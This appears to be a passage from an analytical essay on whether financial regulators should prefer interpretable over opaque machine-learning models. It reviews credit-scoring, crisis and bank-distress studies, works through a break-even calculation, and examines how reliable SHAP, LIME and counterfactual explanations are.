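The regulator's simple model was almost as fair in its approvals as the complex model with a general description, so the complex model's main advantage was accuracy. In the paper's results, the approval gap fell to 1.0 percentage point under the regulator's simple model, a cut of about 3.5 points, and to 1.8 points under the lender's. The introduction understates this cut, with the simple model reducing the gap "by only 1.0 percentage points", and the July 2023 version has the same wording. The regulator's simple model also had the smallest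 gap in average scores, which would matter if the lender used the scores to set interest rates as well.

The accuracy advantage also depends on what counts as simple. A linear model with all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to the 0.0934 of the boosted trees. So when the lender used its simple model, about 85% of the lost accuracy came from dropping variables and only 15% from giving up the complex method. Nobody can take in 518 weights at once, but a regulator could look up any one of them and forbid it. Blattner and colleagues repeated the test with 10 and 20 variables and report that their conclusions held, but did not compare the constrained complex models with a linear model that used all 518 variables.

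In another test, the regulator cared only about the model's error in a recession. The researchers added 50,000 people whose card applications had been rejected and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in bad ones. Without any constraint, the complex model had a recession error of 0.178, slightly worse than the 0.175 of the regulator's simple model. When the regulator used a general description to constrain the complex model, the error fell to 0.156. A targeted description barely improved on that, because much the same variables predict default in good times and bad. Allowing a complex model helped here only because the regulator could also constrain it. The recession was hypothetical, so the test doesn't show that a regulator could have identified these borrowers before a real recession.

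### Six questions about the task

Credit scoring suits this argument because thousands of people default every year, giving the model many similar cases. Danielsson and Uthemann propose six questions for judging whether AI suits a regulatory task. The table applies them to routine supervision, such as checking a bank's loan reports, and to a systemic crisis, in which an authority may have to decide overnight whether to rescue a bank.

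| Question | Routine supervision | Systemic crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI have enough data? | Yes, banks report constantly | No, crises are rare and differ in detail |
| Are the rules of the problem fixed? | Mostly, for as long as a decision takes | No, authorities and banks change them as they go |
| Can the AI get clear objectives? | Usually, such as finding misreported loans | Only vague ones, such as "ensure financial stability" |
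| Does the authority decide alone? | Usually | Rarely, since ministries and foreign authorities are involved |
| Can anyone attribute responsibility for mistakes? | Usually, to the official in charge | With difficulty |
| Would mistakes be catastrophic? | Rarely | Yes |

The relevance of the data matters as well as the quantity. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that before the 2008 crisis nobody had an overview of the market for structured credit, the bundles of loans through which much of the damage spread. Supervisors learned which data they needed only once the crisis was under way. Even now, authorities often can't legally share their data with each other.

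Fixed rules matter because people respond to regulation. Danielsson and Uthemann cite the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. In the decades after the Second World War, for example, economists noticed that unemployment was low when inflation was high. When governments accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, firms and workers adjusted their prices and wages, and unemployment stayed where it was. A model trained on the earlier data would have recommended the policy with high confidence.

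Banks can evade readable rules too, perhaps more easily. If a bank knows that its supervisor inspects the 60 banks with the least capital relative to assets, it knows exactly which ratio to improve. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, expect banks to use AI to find derivatives contracts that work like borrowing but that the leverage ratio treats differently. An opaque score is harder to evade in this way, because a bank has to guess what would lower it.

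Responsibility is harder to assign in a crisis because so many parties have contributed to the systems involved. In a 2025 article for the London School of Economics' Systemic Risk Centre, the same pair discuss a private firm's AI disrupting the market. They doubt that investigators could settle whether the firm, its executives, the supplier or the model's developer was to blame, partly because such systems leave few records of how they reached a decision. On the cost of mistakes, VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and financial stability*, a column on the six questions, puts the cost of the worst crises at trillions of dollars.

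None of the six questions is about whether anyone can explain the model. After answering them, a supervisor could reasonably accept an opaque model for the yearly list of 60 banks, but would hesitate to use even a fully readable model for a rescue decision, because that model would have been trained on the wrong events. Danielsson and Uthemann use the term "wrong-way risk" for this mismatch, in which AI is least reliable when the decision matters most.

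### Should authorities stop asking for explainable models?

Danielsson has since gone further. In *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, he argues that authorities should not "persist in demanding features such as explainable models", which he regards as a concern from before AI. He is referring mainly to the AI that banks use. He thinks authorities can't hold it back because any bank that adopts it gains an advantage and forces its competitors to follow.

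Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, slides for a conference on banking supervision, adds that explanations produced after the fact are partial and often wrong, and that reconstructing a decision years later is probably impossible. He also argues that forcing banks to open their models would weaken their competitive position and help attackers. He would rather have authorities build their own AI and connect it directly to the banks' systems, so they could ask how a bank's AI would respond to a given shock. He would also have central banks set up lending facilities that start automatically, because AI could compress a crisis from days or weeks into minutes or hours, too fast for a committee to respond.

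There are practical and legal objections to Danielsson's position. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, points out in its White Paper 116 that borrowers can't contest an opaque score, lenders struggle to correct it, and the law requires some form of explanation. Banks must follow that law even when they face competition. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues consider explainability essential for accountability and compliance, although they agree with Danielsson that current techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading.

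Opacity also makes it harder to repair the damage. Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) warns that if nobody can interpret what AI is doing in the markets, it is hard to design a remedy. Suppose several banks' systems start selling the same bonds at once. If the systems are responding to a false rumour, the central bank can deny it, but if the banks need cash, the central bank has to lend to them.

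Danielsson needs to show that supervisors must reward banks for using opaque models, but his argument from competition shows only that banks will use them. A supervisor can let a bank trade with a model it can't explain and still refuse to let the bank use that model to set its capital.

His position also leaves more room for explanation than his slogan does. On another slide, he calls for the highest explainability for the most vital problems. The direct links he recommends would let a supervisor change one condition at a time and record how the bank's system responds, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation. These links would not reveal everything because, as he and Uthemann acknowledge in another context, some of the ways AI systems react to each other stay hidden until a real shock occurs. He also wants the triggers for emergency lending in a crisis to be transparent and fixed in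 advance.

Danielsson shows that requiring banks to trace every output to its cause is unrealistic, but the descriptions that Blattner and colleagues propose are much less demanding. A bank can produce one by running a regression on its model's scores, even if nobody understands the model.

### The break-even point for 1,000 banks

Blattner and colleagues analyze a conflict of interest. An authority that runs its own model has less reason to worry about such a conflict, but it still has to decide how much accuracy to give up in case conditions change. The invented example of 1,000 banks shows how to calculate this. With 60 inspections each, the opaque model catches 16 of the 20 distressed banks and the leverage rule catches 12.

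If one inspection costs 1 and each distressed bank that the authority misses costs 50, the model costs 260 in an ordinary year and the rule costs 460. Suppose that conditions change and disrupt the patterns the model has learned, so that it catches only 4 of the 20 distressed banks. The rule also gets worse but still catches 10.

| | Ordinary year | Year of changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 60 + 4 × 50 = 260 | 60 + 16 × 50 = 860 |
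| Leverage rule | 60 + 8 × 50 = 460 | 60 + 10 × 50 = 560 |

If p is the probability that conditions change, the expected losses are

model: 260 × (1 − p) + 860 × p = 260 + 600p

rule: 460 × (1 − p) + 560 × p = 460 + 100p

They are equal when 500p = 200, so the break-even probability is 40%. The authority should use the model if it thinks such a change is less likely than that, and the rule otherwise. Nobody can estimate p precisely, but the authority only needs to judge whether p is above or below 40%. If conditions changed only in crisis years, which are one in 43, p would be about 2% and the model would clearly be the better choice. In the middle of a crisis, the rule is likely better because conditions have probably changed already.

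The cost of 50 does not affect the break-even point as long as a missed bank costs the same in both kinds of year. The model catches 4 more banks than the rule in an ordinary year and 6 fewer in a changed one, so it breaks even when 4 × (1 − p) = 6p. But failures that come together in a crisis tend to do more damage. If each missed bank cost 200 in a changed year instead of 50, the break-even probability would fall to about 14%, because using the model instead of the rule would save 200 in an ordinary year but add 1,200 in losses in a changed one.

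The same arithmetic can be used to value an explanation. If p is 20%, the expected loss is 380 with the model and 480 with the rule, so the authority uses the model. Suppose it then gets an explanation of the model's warnings that lets it detect half of all breakdowns in time, for instance because an official notices that the model is relying on depositors who used to be slow to withdraw their money. In those years the authority switches to the rule and loses 560 instead of 860. This happens with a probability of 10%, so the explanation saves 0.1 × 300 = 30, and the expected loss falls from 380 to 350.

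The explanation is therefore worth 30 inspections, half of the yearly programme. It also makes the model acceptable in less stable conditions, because it raises the break-even probability from 40% to about 57%. If the explanation revealed every breakdown, it would save 60 inspections.

These figures assume that the explanation never leads officials to abandon a model that is working. Each such mistake loses the authority 200, the difference between the rule and the model in an ordinary year. Ordinary years make up 80% of the total, so the saving of 30 disappears if officials wrongly abandon the model in about 19% of them (0.8 × 0.19 × 200 ≈ 30). An explanation that causes more false alarms than that is worse than no explanation, even though it still reveals half of the real breakdowns.

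An authority with more inspectors could protect itself without an explanation of the model by visiting every bank on either list, which would take up to 120 visits instead of 60. Even if the distressed banks caught by the model and the rule overlapped as much as possible, the expected loss would be about 370, slightly less than the 380 for the model alone. If the two tended to catch different banks, the loss could fall below 200.

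## Back-tests: how much accuracy simple models give up in financial risk

The break-even calculation assumed that the opaque model catches 16 of the 20 distressed banks and the leverage rule only 12. If the real gap is smaller, an authority gives up less accuracy by using a model its staff can read. Researchers have measured the gap for financial crises, troubled banks and unpaid loans, and it varies widely. On large sets of consumer loans, it is often close to zero. Complex models have done better at spotting weak banks, while results are mixed on which kind of model is more accurate for financial crises.

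### How researchers compare models

A flexible model can memorise the cases it was built on, so researchers test it on data they held back from training. In cross-validation, they divide the records at random into, say, five groups, train the model on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each group has served as the test. In recursive forecasting, they test the model on each year in order, training it only on earlier years. This is closer to what an authority would do in practice, but it leaves fewer crises to train on.

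Most models produce a probability, and the user decides how high it must be to count as a warning. A lower threshold catches more crises but causes more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the hit rate (the share of crises caught) against the false alarm rate (the share of normal cases flagged) at every threshold. The area under this curve, or AUC, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pre-crisis year than to a randomly chosen normal year. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The false alarm rate is different from the share of warnings that are false. The opaque model in the invented example flagged only 44 of 980 sound banks, or 4.5%, yet 73% of its warnings were false.

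The AUC covers thresholds that no authority would choose, and it ignores how much worse a missed crisis is than a false alarm. Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, therefore use a measure that includes the costs:

loss = μ × (share of crises missed) + (1 − μ) × (share of normal periods flagged)

usefulness = 1 − loss / min(μ, 1 − μ)

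The weight μ measures how much the authority cares about missed crises. The term min(μ, 1 − μ) is the smaller of the losses from always warning and never warning. A perfect model has a usefulness of 1, and a model with negative usefulness is worse than no model. With equal weights, a model that catches 80% of crises and flags 18% of normal years has a loss of 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.19, so its usefulness is 1 − 0.19/0.5 = 0.62.

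Such tests can overstate the advantage of complex models. Countries often have crises at the same time, so a random split may put France in 2006 into the training set and Spain in 2006 into the test set. The model then gets credit for predicting a crisis that was, in effect, already in its training data, which is a form of leakage. The simple model used for comparison may also be weak. Researchers who spend weeks tuning a random forest and then compare it with the most basic regression will probably find that the forest is more accurate, but part of the gain will have come from the tuning.

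### Financial crises: two studies with opposite results

*Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction* (Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues, 2021) used yearly data on 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2016. It left out the world wars, the later years of the Great Depression, the aftermath of each crisis and years with missing figures. This left 1,249 observations, 95 of which fell one or two years before a crisis. The models had to identify those 95 from 12 variables. The most important variables were credit growth and the slope of the yield curve (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates), both at home and abroad.

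The simple benchmark was logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The most accurate model in cross-validation was extremely randomised trees, a set of hundreds of decision trees whose branching points are partly random. The table gives each model's AUC.

| Model | Cross-validation | Forecasts, 1946–2016 | Forecasts, 2004–2016 |
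|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely randomised trees | 0.870 | 0.813 | 0.870 |
| Random forest | 0.855 | 0.792 | 0.846 |
| Support vector machine | 0.832 | 0.808 | 0.911 |
| Neural network | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.872 |
| Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.789 | 0.867 |
| Single decision tree | 0.759 | 0.788 | 0.867 |

The difference of 0.048 between the trees and the regression in cross-validation matters in practice, though it looks small. When the researchers set both models to catch 80% of the pre-crisis years, the trees flagged 18% of normal years and the regression 31%. With 1,154 normal years in the data, that is about 208 false alarms for the trees and 358 for the regression. Roughly 27% of the trees' warnings would be right, compared with 18% of the regression's. An authority that made banks raise more capital after every warning would do so far less often if it used the trees.

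Most of this advantage disappears when the models can learn only from the past. From 1946 to 2016, the trees scored 0.813 and the regression 0.789, and none of the differences between the models was statistically significant. From 2004 the two scored almost the same. Even the single decision tree, which came last by a wide margin in cross-validation, matched the regression. Bluwstein and colleagues prefer cross-validation for their main results because forecasting tests usually contain too few crises to show which of two models is better. That is a fair reason, but the same shortage of crises means an authority can't be confident of getting the larger gain in practice.

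Beutel and colleagues, two of whom worked at Germany's central bank, found that the simple model was better at predicting banking crises. They used quarterly data on 15 advanced economies with 22 banking crises between 1970 and 2016, and tested how well each model predicted whether a crisis would start in five to twelve quarters. The next table shows each model's usefulness with all ten variables and equal weights on misses and false alarms.

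| Model | On the data used to build it | Forecasts from 2005 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Single decision tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Support vector machine | 0.93 | −0.19 |

The random forest fitted past crises almost perfectly, but as a forecaster it was no better than warning all the time. Beutel and colleagues put this down to overfitting, where a model learns accidental features of past cases that don't recur. To show why a near-perfect fit is suspicious, they imagine that half of all periods have a true crisis probability of 80% and the other half 20%. Someone who knew these probabilities would still miss a fifth of the crises and raise false alarms in a fifth of the normal periods, which gives a usefulness of 0.6. A model that scores 0.99 on such data must have learned some of the noise.

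They also blame cross-validation for the success of random forests in earlier studies. This criticism partly applies to the main results of Bluwstein and colleagues, who published later. They kept the two warning years of a single crisis in the same group, but their random split could still put countries that went through the same global crisis in different groups. They got similar results with four kinds of cross-validation, so leakage may not explain much of the gap between the trees and the regression.

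The German result is limited because it rests mostly on one crisis. The forecasts cover about 300 observations, of which about 60 preceded a crisis, and most of those preceded the crisis of 2007–08. The regression remained the best model overall when the researchers changed the weights, the list of crises, the length of the sample and the way they removed long-term trends. But Bluwstein and colleagues cite several other studies in which machine learning performed better. An authority that chooses a logistic regression for crisis warnings may be giving up some accuracy, but nobody has established that it is.

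Some of the advantage of complex models may also come from patterns that a readable model could capture. Bluwstein and colleagues found that credit growth is usually harmless below about 3% a year, while the risk of a crisis rises sharply above that. A regression with a single weight for credit can't represent this bend. When the researchers plotted how much global credit growth contributed to each prediction, a straight line accounted for 40% of the variation and a simple curve for 92%. An additive model could include this curve and remain readable. The study compared the trees with plain regressions and a single decision tree but not with an additive model, so it may overstate how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model.

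### Troubled banks

Individual banks get into trouble more often than whole countries have crises, so models have more cases to learn from, and complex models have done better at predicting bank distress. Suss and Treitel (2019), in *Predicting bank distress in the UK with machine learning*, a Bank of England working paper, used confidential reports that British banks filed between 2006 and 2012. A random forest clearly beat the traditional regressions. To limit leakage, they avoided putting records of the same firm, or of the same quarter, in both the training and test data. The forest also stayed ahead when they changed how much weight they gave to missing a troubled bank relative to raising a false alarm.

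In *Predicting Bank Distress in Europe*, a European Banking Authority staff paper, Malikkidou and Strohbach (2025) reached a similar result for 176 large banks in 27 countries between 2017 and 2023. Their random forest beat logistic regression, a neural network and a single decision tree, both on banks held back from training and on later periods. They also review two studies of failing American banks in which machine learning performed best, although the best method differed between the studies.

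Large banks seldom fail, so both papers had to define distress another way. Suss and Treitel used supervisors' ratings of each bank's risk, which means their test measures how well a model predicts the supervisors' opinion. If the supervisors wrongly considered a bank sound, a model that made the same mistake would count as accurate. The test is good enough for a tool used to choose which files to read first, but it doesn't show that the tool would find problems the supervisors overlook.

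Malikkidou and Strohbach counted a bank as weak if its capital, leverage or liquidity fell close to the required level. For capital, they set the limit at half a percentage point above what supervisors require and recommend, and about one in twenty of their observations fell below it. Such a bank deserves attention but is a long way from failing. European banks were profitable and well capitalised throughout the period, partly because governments supported the economy during the pandemic. The forest may be excellent at predicting which banks will fall close to their required levels in good times, and an authority could reasonably use it to do so.

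Distressed banks made up a small part of the European paper's data, and a model trained on such data can score well by hardly ever predicting distress. The researchers corrected for this by changing the mix of distressed and healthy cases in the training set. Every model, including the regression, then identified distress much better. A study that skips this step may mistake a problem with the data for a weakness in the simple model.

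### Loans and the price of a one-way rule

Researchers can count loan defaults in the thousands. They can also measure more exactly how much accuracy is lost to interpretability, by testing the same complex model with and without a constraint. A common constraint is monotonicity, which means the prediction may move in only one direction as an input rises. For example, more debt may raise the predicted risk of default or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. With a similar constraint on income, a bank can assure its supervisor that no applicant got a worse score for having a higher income.

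Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, added such constraints to boosted trees on five public datasets, using three common software packages. The table gives averages across the packages. Prediction error is again the average squared difference.

| Data | Cases in the test | Inputs constrained | Loss of AUC | Rise in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American peer-to-peer loans | 225,277 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
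| Borrowers in financial distress | 45,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 9,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 3,151 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German consumer credit | 300 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

On the two largest datasets, the constraints barely reduced accuracy. The American loans are the best evidence because the model was trained on loans made up to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018. The German test was too small to show whether the constrained and unconstrained models differed in accuracy.

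The Polish data are more worrying for a bank supervisor because they concern companies, only 4.7% of which went bankrupt. The AUC fell by only 2.4%, but another measure, which depends on how many of the model's warnings are right, fell by between 14% and 16%. When events are rare, the AUC can stay high while the list of flagged companies gets noticeably worse. Koklev suggests that some of the 41 constraints may conflict with how the companies' figures relate to bankruptcy. A rule that more profit always means less risk may fail when an unusually high profit comes from a reckless bet.

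The constrained model is also still a black box in most respects. The constraint guarantees one property that an applicant or supervisor might care about. Koklev's figures therefore measure the accuracy lost by guaranteeing that property, and a fully readable model might lose more.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual borrowers' scores. In *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso describe a test that Alonso ran with José Manuel Carbó of the Bank of Spain and another colleague on data from LendingClub, an American peer-to-peer lender. The accuracy of the free and constrained models differed only in the second decimal place, and both relied on largely the same inputs, such as income and the length of the loan. But the constrained model pulled scores towards the middle. Safe borrowers looked riskier and risky ones safer, and some people who later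 defaulted had their risk scores cut by more than people who repaid. A lender that only wants to set an average interest rate might not notice, but a supervisor looking for the 60 worst banks in 1,000 needs to tell the extremes from the rest, which the constraint made harder.

Firms tend to express the cost of explanation as lost profit. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, the Wharton professor Walter Zhang describes research in which he replaces a firm's opaque targeting system with a rule that fits in a sentence, such as a 10% discount for everyone in Philadelphia. The difference in profit is the firm's cost of explanation, and Zhang expects firms to lose money if the law forces them to use such rules. The public doesn't necessarily lose the same amount. He argues that accurate targeting can get customers better offers where firms compete, but a monopolist can use it to charge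 each customer as much as they will pay. If a bank complains that a readable model would cost it millions in profit, its supervisor should ask how much of that profit comes from better predictions and how much from charging customers more.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She says a well-built interpretable model is often as accurate as an opaque one on structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as income or leverage). Koklev notes that a 2022 survey by Rudin and colleagues describes several cases in which interpretable models did as well or better. Her claim doesn't cover images or free text, so it doesn't show that an interpretable model could replace a language model that summarises documents.

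Her reasoning starts with the noise in financial data. Many borrowers with identical records later behave differently, and no model can predict which of them will default. Once a model has captured the predictable part, it can't become more accurate, and many different models can reach that point. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If thousands of models are almost equally accurate, at least one is likely to be simple enough to read.

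The credit studies mostly support her. Constraints reduced accuracy by almost nothing on the larger datasets, and in the credit test by Blattner and colleagues, a linear model with all the variables was nearly as accurate as boosted trees. Outside finance, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, used short decision trees to assign unemployed people in Switzerland to training programmes. Making the assignment readable and fair reduced people's average chances of finding work only slightly.

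Rudin's argument makes it likely, but not certain, that a good readable model exists, and someone still has to find it. Trying the first simple method in a software package isn't enough. The single decision tree was the least accurate model that Bluwstein and colleagues tested in cross-validation, and the constraints on the Polish data clearly reduced accuracy even though each was economically plausible. Rudin's argument is therefore a good reason to require the developer of an opaque model to show that they seriously tried to build a readable one. An authority that runs its own models could have one team build an opaque model and another build a readable one, with the same data and the same amount of time.

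The two LendingClub models were almost equally accurate overall but gave some borrowers quite different scores, so a person's chance of getting a loan could depend on which model the lender preferred. A bank can choose just as freely among equally accurate internal models, even if all of them are readable.

### Complexity and self-interest in banks' internal models

The Basel Committee warned about black boxes in 2001, while preparing the rules on internal models for credit risk. According to Central Banking's *Cœuré warns of ‘black box’ problem for regulators*, Benoît Cœuré, then head of the BIS's innovation hub, compared banks' use of opaque AI to the complex, opaque internal models of the global financial crisis. He thought it might be no coincidence that banks were using such AI for "capital optimisation", which usually means reducing the capital they need.

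The best evidence on how the models performed comes from Germany, where banks introduced them in stages. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) compares loans assessed with internal models with loans still under the older approach. The default rates that banks estimated for their supervisor were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. Loans made under the internal models also defaulted more often than the others, although banks had to hold less capital against them.

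Banks charged higher interest rates on the loans under internal models, so they seem to have known that these loans were riskier than their reports implied. If complexity alone had confused the banks, they would have set their interest rates too low as well. A later version of the study found that banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from it.

Beutel and colleagues found a different kind of failure. Their random forest missed the 2008 crisis because it was too flexible for the small number of crises it had to learn from, and nobody profited from the error. Both problems can occur in the same bank model. Suppose a bank assumes a default rate of 3.5% when setting its interest rates but reports 2.5% to its supervisor, and 4% of its loans then default. The gap between 3.5% and 4% is an honest forecasting error, which more data or a simpler model might reduce. The gap between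 2.5% and 3.5% exists because reporting a lower figure lets the bank hold less capital, and a simpler model would not remove it if the bank could still choose the model's inputs. The supervisor can find this second gap by comparing the bank's two estimates, without understanding how the model produced either.

Two papers from the Bank of England are often cited as proof that simple measures beat complex ones. In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) looked at about 100 large banks at the end of 2006 and found that the leverage ratio was a significant predictor of which banks later failed, but the official capital ratio, which weights each asset by its supposed risk, was not. In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman and colleagues (2014) found that a short series of yes-or-no questions predicted bank failures about as well as regressions that needed much more information.

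These results are weaker evidence about internal models than people often assume. At the end of 2006, the new credit risk rules had not yet taken effect, and most banks still used fixed weights set by regulators. The official ratio may have failed because those weights were wrong, because banks had spent years moving into assets whose weights were too low for their risk, or both. Most countries outside North America also had no binding leverage ratio, so banks there had little reason to manage it, which may be why it still reflected their real condition. The leverage ratio might have predicted fewer failures if every regulator had enforced it.

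### New kinds of crisis and banks that adapt

A back-test can't show how a model will do in a crisis that differs from those in the data. Bluwstein and colleagues' trees completely missed six of 49 crises, including Spain's in 1977, after the Franco dictatorship ended and the government freed banks from tight controls, and Britain's in 1890, when the bank Barings had lent too much to Argentina. The researchers attribute most of the misses to unclear dates or to risks that national totals don't reveal, such as large losses in one industry or one foreign country. A more readable model would have missed these crises too, unless a user had noticed what information it left out and looked for it.

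Hindsight also affects which variables researchers test. Researchers have known since 2008 that credit and house prices matter, so a study written in 2018 includes them even when it simulates forecasts from 2005. Beutel and colleagues chose their variables in advance on economic grounds to avoid trying combinations until one worked, but they already knew what had happened, and an official in 2005 might have chosen different variables. Hindsight helps both simple and complex models, so it exaggerates how accurate each would have been more than it distorts the comparison between them.

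For loans and individual banks, the main danger is that the test period was too similar to the training period. Koklev's American test covers 2017 and 2018, when the economy was growing, and the European study of bank distress uses a sample that ends in 2023 and includes no severe banking crisis. Neither can show whether, in a deep recession, the complex model would keep its advantage or a constraint would still reduce accuracy only slightly. Researchers could partly check this by training on calm years, testing on the worst years they have, and reporting that result separately from the average.

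No back-test includes banks that know about the model and respond to it. If a supervisor started using the limit from the European study, a bank could stay just above it by selling a few assets at the end of each quarter. An authority can discover this only after it starts using the model. It would have to inspect a random sample of the banks that the model rates as safe and see whether the model misses more problems than it did in the back-test.

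## Tests of explanation methods: whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An authority that keeps an opaque model because it is accurate, for instance at spotting troubled banks, will usually want a post hoc explanation of each warning. The common methods are SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals. Tests on credit data suggest that the best versions of SHAP identify inputs that matter to the score. But sound methods often give different reasons for the same score, and a firm with something to hide can choose among them. A language model that puts the reasons into words can also get them wrong.

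### How Shapley values divide a score

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide what a team earns among its members. SHAP uses his method to divide credit for a prediction among the inputs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that financial firms in the 2024 British survey used SHAP and rankings of inputs by importance more than any other explanation methods.

To see what an input adds, the software compares the prediction with and without it. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other banks, called the reference group, and averages the results. What an input adds also depends on which other inputs the software already knows, so the method averages over every possible order:

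φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the software's average prediction given only the inputs in S. The sum covers every such set. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

In an invented case with two inputs, a model predicts the following risk of distress for one bank:

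| What the software knows about the bank | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| Leverage only | 6% |
| Funding only | 4% |
| Leverage and funding | 14% |

Two inputs can be added in two orders. Leverage adds 4 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes after funding. Funding adds 2 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes after leverage.

leverage: ½ × (6 − 2) + ½ × (14 − 4) = 7

funding: ½ × (4 − 2) + ½ × (14 − 6) = 5

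The two credits add up to 12 points, the difference between the bank's 14% and the starting 2%. Shapley values always add up this way, which is part of their appeal. But leverage alone adds only 4 points and funding alone only 2, which together would make the risk 8%. The other 6 points arise because the bank has both weaknesses, and the method splits those points equally between the two.

A different model, in which leverage always adds 7 points and funding always adds 5, would produce the same explanation. Replacing the bank's leverage with that of other banks would cut the predicted risk by 7 points in that model, but by 10 points in the model in the table, from 14% to 4%. A supervisor who reads the "7" as the gain from fixing the bank's capital would therefore underestimate how much the predicted risk would fall.

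The credits also depend on the reference group. Suppose an analyst compares the bank only with banks that have equally thin capital, and that funding varies as much among them as among other banks. The starting risk is now 6%. Leverage gets no credit because it is the same across the group, so funding gets all 8 of the remaining points, although the bank, the model and the score are the same. Both explanations are correct, but the first explains why the bank is riskier than banks in general, and the second why it is riskier than other thinly capitalised banks.

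Firms may not mention any of this when they pass the numbers on. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues repeat an example from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, in which an insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The customer can't tell from these figures whom the insurer compared them with, or whether vehicle type mattered only because of the driving history.

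The exact calculation also becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Two inputs require four averages, 17 require 131,072, and the 518 variables in the credit test described earlier would require so many that the number has 156 digits. For most models the software therefore estimates the values from a sample, so they may change a little from one run to the next.

### LIME and counterfactuals

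To explain one bank's score, LIME runs the opaque model on many slightly altered copies of the bank and fits a simple model, a weighted sum of the inputs, to the results. The copies closest to the original count most, and the explanation is the size of each input's weight in that sum. A common formula for how much a copy counts is

weight of a copy = exp(−distance² / width²)

The user chooses the width, which can change the explanation completely. Suppose a model's score jumps from 4% to 14% when a bank's capital falls below 5% of its assets, and the bank being assessed has 4.8%. With a narrow width, only copies between 4.7% and 4.9% count. They all get the same score, so LIME gives capital no weight. With a larger width, copies above 5% count too, and capital becomes the main reason. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that LIME describes its simple model,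 not the original, so users also need to know how closely the two match around the case.

A counterfactual method searches for the smallest change that would alter the result. If the authority flags banks with a predicted risk above 10%, the bank in the table could get off the list in at least two ways. An ordinary level of capital would lower its risk to about 4%, and an ordinary level of funding would lower it to about 6%. The supervisor can then see that fixing either weakness would be enough, which the Shapley values did not show. But to compare the size of the two changes, the software needs a rule for how many points of stable funding equal one point of capital. There may also be far more than two counterfactuals. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found more than 100 for each person in a public set of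 German credit records with 20 inputs.

### Small changes in the case

If two banks are almost identical and get almost the same score, a supervisor would expect the reasons to be almost the same too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, an early test of this, measured instability as

instability at x = largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where x is the case, x′ is any case close to it, and e is the explanation as a list of numbers. The ratio is high if a tiny change in the case causes a large change in the explanation. No particular value counts as good, so the measure is useful mainly for comparing methods.

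LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but their explanations for a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. Another example used a method that highlights the parts of a photo that matter most to the model. The researchers altered a picture of a dog so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. The probability the model gave to the right breed went from 73.08% to 73.07%, but the highlighted areas were very different.

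An unstable explanation can still be faithful. If the model relies on different things in similar cases, an accurate explanation has to change too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept unstable explanations for developers who want to trace every influence on an output, but think that people who want to understand the underlying problem need explanations that hold across similar cases.

Newer tests still show instability, though their results differ on which method is worse. In *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), LIME and SHAP both scored below 0.5 on average for a neural network on two financial datasets, which the paper treats as highly unstable, and the main analysis leaves both methods out. DeepLIFT, which uses the network's internal signals, did better. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had also found that methods with access to the model's internals were steadier, but a supervisor who can only submit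 cases to a bank's model can't use such methods.

*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found LIME less stable than SHAP, but *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found LIME the most stable method on German credit data. The papers measure stability differently, so a bank could probably find a published test that favours whichever method it uses. LIME's stability also depended on the model. In the 2026 paper, its stability index on the German credit records was 0.79 for a random forest and 0.64 for one version of boosted trees. A supervisor would do better to ask for a stability test on the bank's own model and data.

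Retraining a model can change the reasons given for its decisions. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP values across repeated runs of a credit card default model and found that their consistency depended on how important the variable was. If a bank rebuilds its model every quarter, its supervisor may see different reasons for a borrower's score even when nothing about the borrower has changed.

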